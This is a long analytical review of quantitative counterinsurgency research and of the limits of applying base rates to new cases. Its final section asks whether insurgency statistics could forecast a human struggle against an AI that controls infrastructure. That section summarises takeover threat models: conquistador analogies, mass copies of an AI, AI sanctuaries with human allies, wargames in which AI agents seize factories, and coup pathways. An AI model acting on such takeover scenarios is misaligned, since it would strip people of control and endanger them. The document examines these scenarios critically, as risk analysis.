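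In a 2013 article on colonial counterinsurgency, the political scientist Paul MacDonald emphasizes how the politics of colonial rule changed. A colonial army in 1880 often fought one community at a time, recruited that community's rivals, and faced rebels with no foreign backer. By the 1950s, rebels in many colonies claimed to speak for a whole nation and could get weapons and training from communist states.

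RAND's larger study allows a partial check. It excluded 11 colonial and apartheid wars, and putting them back lowers the government success rate from 47 to about 40 percent. Even without those wars, the modern rate is far below the 81 percent of the earlier period, so they alone do not explain the decline. This does not refute the political explanation, which also has to account for why colonial armies used to win so often.

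These explanations are hard to separate because the conditions changed together. Vehicles, nationalism and foreign sponsors all became more common during the twentieth century, so there are few wars for a regression to compare in which one condition was present without the others.

Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, found that most civil wars that began during the Cold War were insurgencies, but that insurgencies no longer dominated afterwards. They attribute this change to the international system's effect on the military strength of states and rebels, and argue that insurgency is not an option for rebels everywhere and at all times. A dataset that includes only guerrilla wars therefore covers a smaller share of recent civil wars than of those in the 1960s, and its trend may not hold for other civil wars.

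### Mechanised armies

Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers an army had for each vehicle, and found that more mechanised armies were less likely to win. They report a pseudo-R² of between 0.02 and 0.20 for their models. The usual version of this statistic is:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood with no predictors)

If governments win half of all wars, someone with no other information would give each actual outcome a probability of 50 percent. A model with a pseudo-R² of 0.02 raises that to a geometric average of about 51 percent, and one with 0.20 raises it to about 57 percent. A low value means that most of the difference between won and lost wars remains unexplained, although the coefficient for mechanisation can still be correct.

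An army's vehicle count is also a poor guide to the troops who fight a particular war. In addition to their statistical analysis, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, the mechanised 4th Infantry Division and the 101st Airborne Division, which relied more on foot patrols. Both have the same score in the large dataset because they belonged to the same army.

Later studies have examined different outcomes. Caverley and Sechser (2017), in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, found that mechanisation is associated with longer civil wars. This is compatible with Lyall and Wilson's result but does not replicate it, because a longer war does not imply that the army loses. If mechanisation halved both sides' yearly chances of victory, for example, wars would last longer but each side would win as often as before.

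Research on Iraq is more favourable to armour. Van Wie and Walden (2022), in *Troops or Tanks*, studied operations in Ramadi and Basra and concluded that how a unit uses its vehicles matters more than how many it has. In their account, armour helps most when troops are clearing an area where insurgents are strong. Once the area is calmer, soldiers need less protection, and tips from civilians become more valuable.

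If the effect of mechanisation varies with the situation, its average depends on which situations a dataset contains. Suppose armour raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points in heavy fighting and lowers it by 20 points in quiet areas. The average effect is then −8 points in a dataset where 30 percent of operations involve heavy fighting and +8 points in one where 70 percent do, so two studies could report opposite signs and both be correct.

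*Excessive Force or Armored Restraint* (Van Wie and Walden, 2023) compared units across Iraq, using data on mechanisation down to the battalion for each district and month, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's summary in *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*. Mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than dismounted ones, probably sparing hundreds of Iraqis between 2004 and 2008. The proposed reason is that crews behind armour have more time to decide before they shoot. Commanders presumably sent armour to the more violent districts, but that would make mechanised units look worse in a simple comparison, so it would not explain their lower casualties. However, the study measures harm to civilians, and a unit that causes less of it does not necessarily defeat insurgents.

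*Counterinsurgency Myths & Methods* (Lee 2025) challenges the preference for foot patrols with the campaign in Tal Afar, Iraq, which American officials had treated as a model. By early 2005, the light cavalry company responsible for the city could no longer enter it without unacceptable losses. The 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment took over and spent the summer sending tank patrols through the streets to locate the insurgents. It built a 12-mile earth barrier around the city. In September, after air strikes, it attacked with about 8,000 soldiers. A week-long evacuation preceded the final assault. The regiment then set up 26 outposts inside the city.

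Lyall and Wilson theorise that armour cuts soldiers off from what civilians know. But in Tal Afar violence fell, and residents began to provide more reliable information after an armoured force had taken control. Lee also argues that reconstruction money and tribal engagement helped only once the fighting had reduced the violence.

The case weakens the claim that light infantry is always better, but it cannot show that armour caused the success. The regiment replaced a small, exhausted unit, so the numbers of soldiers and armoured vehicles rose together. Tal Afar is also only one city, and its peace did not last, since the Islamic State captured it in 2014.

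### How many troops a government needs

In 2006, a US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants in the area of operations, or 100,000 troops for a region of five million people. Analysts call the number of troops relative to population force density. The older measure, force ratio, is the number of government troops per insurgent.

Kneece and colleagues tested the manual's figure on 41 counterinsurgencies from the Center for Army Analysis database. They estimated the chance that the government would avoid military defeat as:

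*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.766 − 0.047*d*))

Here *d* is the number of troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The formula gives a 50 percent chance of success at a density of 16, 54 percent at 20 and 75 percent at 40. The study concludes that 20 is a sensible minimum, but that governments may need 40 to 50 to be highly confident of success.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. The study reports that governments succeeded in 15 of 18 wars with densities of 40 or more (83 percent), but in only four of eight wars with densities between 20 and 40 (50 percent). It also reports four losses among all 25 wars with densities above 20. Three of those losses were in the high-density group, so only one came from the seven or eight wars in the middle group. Governments therefore avoided defeat in about 86 percent of the middle group, no worse than at higher densities. The 50 percent figure may count only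 outright wins, while the 83 percent figure also counts indecisive outcomes. If success is defined the same way for both groups, the main difference is between wars above and below 20.

Kneece and colleagues acknowledge that even the basic relationship loses statistical significance if any one of three choices is reversed. They counted only the people living where the fighting took place, treated an indecisive outcome as a success, and scored five wars as indecisive that many others count as losses. For example, they scored Algeria, Angola and Mozambique as indecisive because the colonial powers withdrew after largely defeating the insurgents.

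The table below gives the p-values from their regressions. A p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if the predictor had no real association with the outcome. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Predictor | Government wins outright | Government does not lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Troops per inhabitant | 0.251 | 0.011 |
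| Troops per insurgent | 0.080 | 0.311 |
| Forces from a developed nation | 0.126 | 0.028 |

Troops per inhabitant predict whether a government avoids defeat, but not whether it wins. Troops per insurgent show the reverse pattern, though neither result is significant. A researcher who defined success as winning would therefore reach a different conclusion about how many troops to send than one who defined it as avoiding defeat.

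Kneece and colleagues found that governments were more likely to lose when forces from a developed nation took part. Connable and Libicki's figures show the opposite if avoiding defeat counts as success, since governments with direct foreign help avoided it slightly more often than those without any. The difference may arise because Kneece and colleagues' wording also covers colonial powers, such as France in Algeria, that were fighting to keep their own rule rather than helping another government. Kneece and colleagues also point out that developed nations tend to send combat troops only after other kinds of help have failed, so the correlation may partly reflect how badly those wars were already going.

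Measuring troop density against the population of the area of operations makes sense, because soldiers in a quiet province do little to secure a violent one. The choice makes a large difference in some wars, such as Sri Lanka's, where there were about 11 troops per 1,000 people nationally and 60 in the area of the fighting. But the size of that area depends partly on how well the war is going. Suppose a government has 100,000 troops. If it confines the rebels to a region of two million people, its density is 50 per 1,000. If the revolt spreads to ten million people, the density falls to 10. A high density can therefore result from containing an insurgency as well as help to contain it.

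Force ratio avoids this problem but needs a count of the insurgents, which is often little better than a guess. Analysts disagree over whether to count a teenager who is paid to bury a bomb or a woman who smuggles supplies. According to Kneece and colleagues, the American and British databases differ by a factor of two on insurgent numbers in half of the cases they share.

An error of that size can greatly change the forecast. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reports that against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every war in which they had five or fewer troops per insurgent, lost half with six to ten, and won three-quarters with more than ten. A government with 110,000 troops is in the group that usually won if it faces 10,000 insurgents (11:1), but just above the group that always lost if it faces 20,000 (5.5:1).

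Several studies nevertheless find that force ratio matters. Andrew Hossack, of the British laboratory, found that governments doubled their odds of success when they had four times as many troops per insurgent. At that rate, raising the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent would take about five times as many troops. Analysts at the Center for Army Analysis found a smaller effect. An earlier RAND study of 89 insurgencies that Martin Libicki compiled also identified force ratio as a major influence, but it did not report significance tests.

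The evidence on force density is more divided. The Dupuy Institute found no correlation between force density and outcomes in its own data. But its *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016), a summary of seven large-N studies, includes a 2009 study by Steven Goode that did find a meaningful relationship. Jeffrey Friedman's 2011 study of 171 campaigns found that having more troops per inhabitant in the area of operations was associated with success, but the relationship was modest and there was no threshold at 20 or any other number.

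The American military has since stopped using the figure. Small Wars Journal reports that the main counterinsurgency manuals, as revised in 2013 and 2014, contained no benchmarks for force levels. That seems a reasonable response to the data. More troops probably help, but commanders can't work out from any of these studies how many are enough.

### Regime type, terrain and duration

Zhukov showed that the record of democracies in counterinsurgency changes with the definition of success, and Getmansky found no clear association between democracy and victory after matching similar governments. The poor record of anocracies, regimes between democracy and autocracy, is also uncertain. In Zhukov's data, they did better than autocracies under the lenient definition and worst of all under the strict one, which requires a longer peace.

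The advantage that governments had in open terrain also disappears under Zhukov's strict definition. Fearon and Laitin's finding about mountains concerns where civil wars begin, so it isn't evidence about who wins them.

The datasets appear to contradict each other on duration. In RAND's 30-case study, government wins took much longer than losses, but Arreguín-Toft argues that wars last longer when the two sides use different approaches, and that delay favours the weaker side.

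The datasets' rules for which wars to include may explain much of this. Pooling guerrilla and conventional wars makes long wars appear to favor governments, given the contrast Balcells and Kalyvas found between the two kinds, even if time helps neither side. The conventional wars in Arreguín-Toft's dataset are all between a strong side and a weak one, and the weak side tends to lose them quickly, so including them makes short conflicts appear to favor the strong side.

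### The findings compared

The table lists the main findings and the reason for each disagreement. "Coding" means how researchers measured outcomes and predictors, "cases" means which wars they included, and "model" means how they analysed the data.

| Finding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or no effect | What the dispute concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments win less often than before the First World War | Lyall and Wilson; Arreguín-Toft; Zhukov (lenient definition) | Zhukov (strict definition) | coding; the cause is a dispute about the model |
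| Mechanised armies do worse | Lyall and Wilson; Caverley and Sechser (longer wars only) | Van Wie and Walden; Lee (both on Iraq) | model and cases |
| More troops per inhabitant help | Kneece and colleagues (avoiding defeat); Friedman; Goode | The Dupuy Institute; Kneece and colleagues (outright wins) | coding |
| More troops per insurgent help | Hossack; Center for Army Analysis; The Dupuy Institute (popular insurgencies) | Kneece and colleagues (not significant) | coding, especially insurgent numbers |
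| Foreign troops make government success less likely | Kneece and colleagues (avoiding defeat); Connable and Libicki (outright wins) | Connable and Libicki (avoiding defeat) | coding and cases |
| Insurgents with outside support win more often | Lyall and Wilson; Connable and Libicki | Rubin and Malone doubt that support causes escalation | model |
| Democracies do better than autocracies | Zhukov (lenient definition) | Zhukov (strict definition); Getmansky | coding, cases and model |
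| Governments do better in open country than in cities | Zhukov (lenient definition) | Zhukov (strict definition) | coding |
| Long wars favour governments | RAND's 30-case study; Balcells and Kalyvas (guerrilla wars) | Arreguín-Toft | cases |

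## When a finding can be applied outside its sample

Insurgents with outside support win more often in both Lyall and Wilson's data and RAND's, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. But both datasets cover past wars, and forecasters usually want to know about a war that isn't in either. Applying the pattern to a new war is reasonable if it closely resembles the old ones, but the more it differs, the more the forecast depends on assumptions that can't be tested against past wars.

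### Choosing a reference class

Suppose rebels have been fighting a colonial power for eight years and have a sanctuary in a friendly neighbouring state. Connable and Libicki's table gives at least four base rates for their chances, even if we count only wars with a clear winner.

| Past wars used for comparison | Insurgent wins |
| --- | --- |
| All wars with a clear winner | 26 of 54 = 48% |
| Wars that ended between their 8th and 20th years | 10 of 22 = 45% |
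| Wars with a voluntary sanctuary | 20 of 32 = 63% |
| Wars for independence or majority rule | 8 of 9 = 89% |

The rebels' war fits all four descriptions, which makes it an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. One event can belong to many sets of cases with different base rates, and the counts don't show which set to use.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects not only frequentism, which defines a probability as the share of cases in some class, but also rival views, including versions of the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. People often treat the problem as a flaw in frequentism, but a forecaster who distrusts frequencies must still decide which features of the war to take into account.

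Hájek answers part of the problem by treating every probability as conditional. On this view, the rebels have one chance of winning given that they have a sanctuary and another given that they are fighting a colonial power. The 63 and 89 percent figures then don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different facts. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which figure to act on.

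A common rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics. Here that class might be long colonial wars in which the insurgents had a sanctuary, but there are only a handful. If insurgents had won three out of four, the 95 percent confidence interval for their win rate would run from about 30 to 95 percent. Adding a few more details would shrink the class to the war in question, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

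The problem is easier to manage for someone who makes many predictions. An insurer that forecasts a 5 percent crash risk for some drivers can check whether 5 percent of them crash, both among the young drivers and among the owners of old cars, and correct its forecasts for any group where the rate differs. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem in this way but cannot solve it for an individual case. Insurgency forecasting is closer to the individual case, because forecasters have few wars to predict and may wait decades for the results.

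### Cases outside the range of the data

A new war can also combine features that no past war combined. King and Zeng's *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) provides a test for this that uses only the predictors, so researchers can apply it without choosing a statistical model or knowing any outcomes.

The test depends on the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. If researchers know how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three, they can make a fair guess about two, which is interpolation. A guess about four is extrapolation, and it depends much more on whether they expect aid to keep rising, level off or fall. With one predictor, a new case requires extrapolation if its value is outside the range of the data. With two predictors, King and Zeng picture the cases as nails in a cork board with a rubber band stretched around them.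 The area inside the band is the convex hull, and any new case outside it requires extrapolation. The same definition works for any number of predictors.

The test is strict when the predictors are yes-or-no, because any combination not seen in past wars falls outside the hull, even if each of its features is common. For example, the four combinations of sanctuary and sponsorship form the corners of a square. If past wars occupy only three corners, their hull is a triangle that excludes the fourth.

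Suppose that insurgents win 20 percent of wars when they have neither a sanctuary nor a sponsor and 40 percent when they have either one alone, and that none have ever had both. Each rule in the table fits those figures exactly.

| Rule | Forecast for insurgents with both |
| --- | --- |
| A second advantage adds nothing | 40% |
| Each advantage adds 20 percentage points | 60% |
| Each advantage multiplies the odds by 2.67, as in a logistic regression | 64% |

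No past war can show which rule is right. Fitting the logistic regression would give 64 percent and a confidence interval, but the interval would be valid only if the third rule is correct.

Each added yes-or-no predictor doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten predictors allow 1,024. The 73 concluded wars in Connable and Libicki's table can cover at most 73 of these, or 7 percent, which leaves at least 951 outside the hull. Some of those would probably never occur in a real war, so the chance that the next war is outside the hull is less than 93 percent, but nobody can work out how much less from the 73 wars alone.

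The hull test gives only a yes or a no, so King and Zeng also measure how far a new case is from each past one. For each predictor, they divide the difference between the two cases by that predictor's range in the data, then average the results. If every predictor is a yes-or-no question, the distance is the share of answers that differ, so two wars that differ on two answers out of ten are 0.2 apart. The calculation fails if a predictor never varied in the past, such as whether the incumbent was human, because it would mean dividing by a range of zero.

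King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove that the possible disagreement between two models grows with this kind of distance. Suppose the models agree at the centre of the data, and their forecasts change by at most *L*₁ and *L*₂ per unit of distance. At a distance *d* from the centre:

difference between the forecasts ≤ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × *d*

If two models' forecasts can each change by up to 5 percentage points for every 0.1 of distance from the data, they can differ by up to 10 points at a distance of 0.1 and 60 points at 0.6. The models may happen to agree far from the data, but that wouldn't be evidence that either is right.

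Extrapolation is common in political science. King and Zeng took 5,814 records, each covering one country in one year, and asked what would have happened if every autocracy had been a full democracy and vice versa. Only 28 percent of these imagined cases were inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside, because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside.

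King and Zeng also re-examined a study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis of 124 civil wars since the Second World War. Doyle and Sambanis estimated that the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times as high with a large UN operation that included civilian tasks such as running elections. Only seven wars had such an operation, and all seven had a signed peace treaty, compared with about a fifth of the others. When King and Zeng imagined each war with its UN status reversed, none of the resulting cases was inside the hull.

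King and Zeng then changed the model in one way, by letting the effect of a UN operation vary with the length of the war. The new model fitted slightly better, and the two models gave nearly the same predictions for all but six of the actual wars. Their predictions for the imagined wars were almost unrelated. In the new model, a UN operation multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.3 after a very short war, and by more after longer ones. We therefore can't tell from these data how much peacekeeping helps, though the result doesn't show that it fails.

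Sambanis and Alexandros Michaelides responded with other measures of whether the data can support an answer. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) reply that those measures rely on assumptions that observational data cannot test, but they accept that their own test may be too cautious if the assumptions are true. The test can be too strict because adding an irrelevant predictor, such as whether a war began in an even-numbered year, could put an ordinary new war outside the hull. It can also be too lenient, because a war may match past ones on every recorded predictor and differ in something nobody recorded.

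### Carrying an effect to a new setting

If researchers understand how two settings differ, they can sometimes adjust for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from experiments on an old one and observations of both. Their example is a treatment that researchers test in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then:

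*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

The asterisk marks New York, *y* is the outcome, and do(*x*) means that someone assigns the treatment instead of observing who chooses it. For each age group *z*, the researcher multiplies the Los Angeles result by that group's share of New York's population. The sum over all age groups is the expected result in New York.

The same method could apply to sanctuary. Suppose a foreign sanctuary raises the chance of victory by 30 percentage points for groups with no refuge at home and by 5 points for groups that have a refuge at home. If 60 percent of past groups had no refuge at home, the average effect was 20 points (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5). In a new set of wars where only 20 percent of groups have no refuge at home, the average effect would be 10 points (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5).

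To make this adjustment, the researcher must know that a refuge at home changes the effect and must have measured whether groups had one in both sets of wars. The old wars must also include groups with and without such a refuge. If every past group had lacked one, nobody could have estimated the 5-point effect.

Adjusting for a stand-in can make the answer worse. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researcher has recorded language skills but not age. These skills vary with age but don't affect how people respond to treatment. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if New Yorkers have different language skills because they are older, but not if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just learn these skills earlier. The recorded data fit both explanations, so the researcher needs other information about the cities to choose between them. Conflict researchers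 often use income per head as a stand-in for how well a state can police its territory. This raises a similar problem, because an oil exporter can have a high income and a weak police force.

Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a diagram of causes and effects, with a mark on every mechanism that may differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. If every mechanism has a mark, no finding carries over, and researchers must study the new setting from scratch. Drawing the diagram forces researchers to state their assumptions, whereas Pearl and Bareinboim think they usually prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

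The formula starts with an effect from an experiment, but the findings on sanctuary and sponsorship in insurgencies are correlations that may partly reflect how sponsors choose which groups to support. If the original estimate is biased, the adjusted one probably will be too.

### Differences in context, outcome and time

External validity is the extent to which a study's conclusions hold beyond its sample. Political scientists rarely analyse it formally. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, found such an analysis in only 11 percent of the experimental studies and 13 percent of the observational causal studies that the *American Political Science Review* published between 2015 and 2019. None of the studies discussed the conditions under which generalising would be credible.

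Egami and Hartman distinguish a change of population from a change of context. Suppose researchers test a way to raise voter turnout in both safe and competitive Florida districts. They can adjust the result for a state with more competitive districts, as in the New York example. If they tested it only in safe districts, they have no result from competitive districts to adjust. To apply a finding in a new context, they must have measured everything that would make the effect differ there, which no experimental design can guarantee.

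The direction of an effect may hold in a new setting even if its size doesn't. Egami and Hartman propose testing an effect on deliberately varied populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts to see how widely its direction holds. The finding on direct foreign help for governments fails even a simple version of this test, because its direction depends on how researchers count mixed endings. The link between outside support and insurgent victory has the same direction in two datasets with different rules. That is useful evidence about a new war if the effect there is within the range of past effects, but the past wars can't establish that it is.

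*External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly 2021) lists six ways a new case can differ from a study's sample. The table applies them to the finding that sponsored insurgents win more often.

| What may differ | Question about sponsorship |
| --- | --- |
| Mechanism | Did sponsors help by supplying weapons, and are weapons what the new group lacks? |
| Setting | Does the new war have borders that supplies can cross? |
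| Treatment | Is the new sponsor offering money, training or troops? |
| Outcome | Does winning still mean taking power, or only surviving? |
| Units | Has the new group reached the size of those in the data? |
| Time | Did the finding depend on superpower rivalry during the Cold War? |

Findley and colleagues reject many researchers' assumption that a large dataset covering many countries and years settles these questions, partly because such datasets often measure causes and outcomes poorly. They also distinguish between generalising a finding to the population its sample came from and transporting it to a different population, which is usually harder to justify. Applying RAND's results to another modern insurgency is closer to generalising, but applying them to a kind of conflict that has never occurred is transporting.

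### Discounting old evidence

A forecaster who considers past wars only partly relevant can count each one as a fraction of a case. King and Zeng suggest something similar when they advise researchers to give less weight to cases far from the question, or to discard them. One method is the power prior, which gives the old data a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If insurgents won *s* past wars and failed to win *f* others, the plausibility of each possible success rate *p* is proportional to:

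prior(*p*) × [*p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ]ʷ

The prior is what the forecaster believes before looking at the data. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, and it gives an average estimate of:

(1 + *ws*) / (2 + *w*(*s* + *f*))

For Connable and Libicki's 73 concluded wars, *s* is 26 and *f* is 47. At a weight of 5 percent, the table counts as 1.3 wins and 2.35 other endings, so the estimate is 2.3 / 5.65, or 41 percent.

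| Weight on past wars | Equivalent number of wars | Estimated insurgent success | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 73 | 36% | 26–47% |
| 50% | 36.5 | 36% | 22–52% |
| 20% | 14.6 | 37% | 17–61% |
| 5% | 3.65 | 41% | 8–79% |
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 2.5–97.5% |

The range at 5 percent weight is more than three times as wide as at full weight. The estimate also rises, but only because the uniform prior averages 50 percent and the old wars no longer outweigh it. Another forecaster might start by treating insurgent victory, government victory and a mixed ending as equally likely, which gives a prior average of 33 percent. The estimate at 5 percent weight would then be 35 percent instead of 41, while the estimate at full weight would fall by only half a point.

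To estimate how much weight to give the record of the 73 wars, a forecaster would need outcomes from the new kind of war to compare with it. If insurgents won nine of the first ten new wars, that would be a strong reason to give the old record little weight. Before any new war has ended, weights of 5 and 50 percent fit the evidence equally well, so the forecaster has to choose a weight by judging how similar the two kinds of war are.

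Giving old wars less weight widens the forecast's range and moves the estimate towards the prior, but it doesn't correct for a known difference between the old wars and the new one. If the new incumbent could track everyone's movements, for instance, insurgents would probably do worse than in the past. The forecaster would need to lower the estimate of insurgent success, but discounting the old wars with a uniform prior would raise it towards 50%.

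### Using a rough base rate anyway

Despite these problems, people who ignore base rates often forecast badly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described working with a team in Israel to write a school curriculum. Its members, including an expert on curriculum projects, expected to finish in about two years. When someone asked the expert about similar teams, he recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

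Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts for two decades and found that many experts did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. In later forecasting tournaments, he and his colleagues found that about an hour of training, including practice in using comparison classes, made volunteers more accurate.

A base rate doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on an overconfident forecast. One common measure of forecasting error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives the same probability *f* for many wars and the true success rate is *p*, the average score is:

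*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The forecast closer to the true rate gets the lower, and therefore better, score. Always forecasting 36 percent beats always forecasting 90 percent if the true rate is below 63 percent, but it beats an uninformed guess of 50 percent only if the true rate is below 43 percent. A poorly matched base rate may therefore score better than an overconfident forecast and still score worse than an uninformed guess.

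The forecasting research mostly concerns events with clear precedents, and the tournaments used questions that resolved fairly soon. Kahneman's colleague, for example, could remember other curriculum teams. Without close precedents, forecasters have more freedom to choose a reference class that suits them. Someone who sympathised with the anti-colonial rebels could quote the 89 percent rate, and an opponent could quote 45 percent from the same table. Reporting several rates, with the reasons for each, at least makes the choice visible. Scoring forecasts would eventually show which classes produce the best ones, but only for kinds of events that happen repeatedly.

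## Applying insurgency statistics to a conflict between humans and an AI

Suppose an AI gained control of the power stations, communications and factories that people depend on, and some of them fought back. Insurgents have often beaten much stronger enemies, so it is tempting to use their record to estimate the human side's chances. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. An AI that controls infrastructure resembles an incumbent.
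2. Humans who resist it resemble insurgents.
3. Insurgents often win or obtain concessions.
4. So humans would have a real chance of winning or obtaining concessions.

The third premise has the most supporting data. In Connable and Libicki's table, insurgents won 36 percent of the concluded wars and got at least part of what they wanted in 62 percent. But the conclusion holds only if the first two premises are also true and if the conditions that helped past insurgents would exist for people fighting an AI.

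### How writers on AI takeover use history

Several writers have compared an AI takeover to past events, but none of the works described here uses the insurgency datasets. In one of the best-known comparisons, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked at three conquerors of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque took ports around the Indian Ocean.

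Kokotajlo was answering the view that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he argues that the conquerors had better weapons and tactics but nothing like a godlike advantage. They started small, found local allies and used each victory to gain more. According to the discussion after the talk, native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army.

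This argument requires only that a small group with a moderate advantage can sometimes conquer a large society. It does not establish how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo already knew of Cortés and Pizarro as extreme cases, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. Asked about failures, he guessed that between six and twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Counting Cortés and Pizarro, that would make two successes in 8 to 14 expeditions, or 14 to 25 percent, though most of the failed parties never met an empire to conquer. Smallpox also helped Cortés by killing many of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo cautions that the cases prove nothing about AI.

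Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases his argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* mainly on how many copies of an AI could run at once. He imagines a human-level AI that takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks these copies could earn money to buy more hardware and soon number in the billions.

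Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "We'd Lose". The chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, discusses why people would struggle to counter or contain a superintelligent AI and which technologies it might develop. A sceptical review in Lawfare argues that the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

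In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) also criticises loose appeals to the "outside view", a term that originally meant forecasting from a reference class. Kokotajlo recommends separate names for reference class forecasting, analogy and the other methods that people now call the outside view. The post opens with someone's claim that because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI with general human-level abilities), any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo calls this backwards, because the method would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to study.

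By these definitions, the conquistador comparison is an analogy. Applying the insurgents' 36 percent success rate to a war with an AI is reference class forecasting only if that war belongs with the 73 wars in the table. Otherwise, it is also an analogy.

### Which side would be the incumbent

Many accounts of AI takeover cast the AI as the rebel. Karnofsky compares AIs to a population that avoids attacking its government when it would lose, and waits until its members see a chance to win together. RAND also cast the AI as the rebel in a series of exercises called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the advisers learned that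 the attackers were AI agents, which were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories.

Treating the AI as the insurgent instead of the government hardly changes the base rate, since the two sides won about equally often in Connable and Libicki's table. But it reverses what the predictors imply. The AI would now benefit from sanctuary. Karnofsky describes one such sanctuary, an "AI headquarters" that human allies officially own and where the AI can safely run servers and factories. The AI would also risk early discovery. Most of the Ugandan rebel groups that Janet Lewis studied failed within weeks, and many rogue AIs might too, although a program that can copy itself is harder to eliminate than a rebel group of a dozen men.

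The AI would become an incumbent only when it governed people, and controlling their power grid would not be enough. A coup is one way it could come to govern. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean army's overthrow of President Salvador Allende in 1973 as a precedent for sudden AI takeover, and suggests that an autonomous AI could one day coordinate something similar remotely.

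An AI that took power this way would inherit police, courts and tax offices, so it would closely resemble the incumbents in the datasets. But it would also depend on the people who staffed those institutions. The first premise therefore fits less well the fewer humans the AI needs to obey it, and it fits worst if the AI can rule through machines alone.

### Whether the resistance would be an insurgency

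Humans might lose control without any fighting. A conflict dataset would not include such a loss, because nobody would die in battle. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, discuss a gradual loss of human decision-making. They recommend that organisations check whether they could restore it if the loss accelerated, which requires keeping people with the necessary expertise.

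*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which society stays passive as AI advances. It argues that organised anti-AI movements may form if governments do not respond to the harm from AI with measures such as redistribution or protected jobs. It compares such movements to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, without claiming that history will repeat itself. But these movements would oppose AI entrepreneurs and people who depend on AI. Any war between the two sides would be among humans, so the insurgency data would apply to it much better than to a war against an AI.

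If people fought an AI, they might be more united than most insurgents. Civil wars divide a population, whereas almost everyone would have a reason to oppose an AI that threatened everyone. However, an AI could win allies by offering money or protection to people who disliked their rulers, much as the Spanish found allies among peoples who resented the Aztecs.

The resistance would also have to grow into a full war, and the 36 percent figure leaves out the many groups whose resistance never does. A short story in Small Wars Journal (2025) imagines rebels adapting standard resistance doctrine to life under a surveillance AI. Their underground is an encrypted network instead of secret cells, and their part-time helpers are sympathisers who corrupt the AI's data from inside. The story is not evidence that the plan would work, but it illustrates the practical difficulty of organising through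 digital systems that the enemy watches.

### The missing cases of total destruction

The third premise is true of the wars in the datasets, but Lyall and Wilson say that their data undercount groups and societies that were destroyed entirely. Some left few records, and others never fought back enough to meet the criteria for inclusion.

These are the cases closest to the worst AI scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book, that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume the Earth's resources and wipe out humanity in the process. Most incumbents in the datasets wanted to rule a population, so they had reasons to keep it alive.

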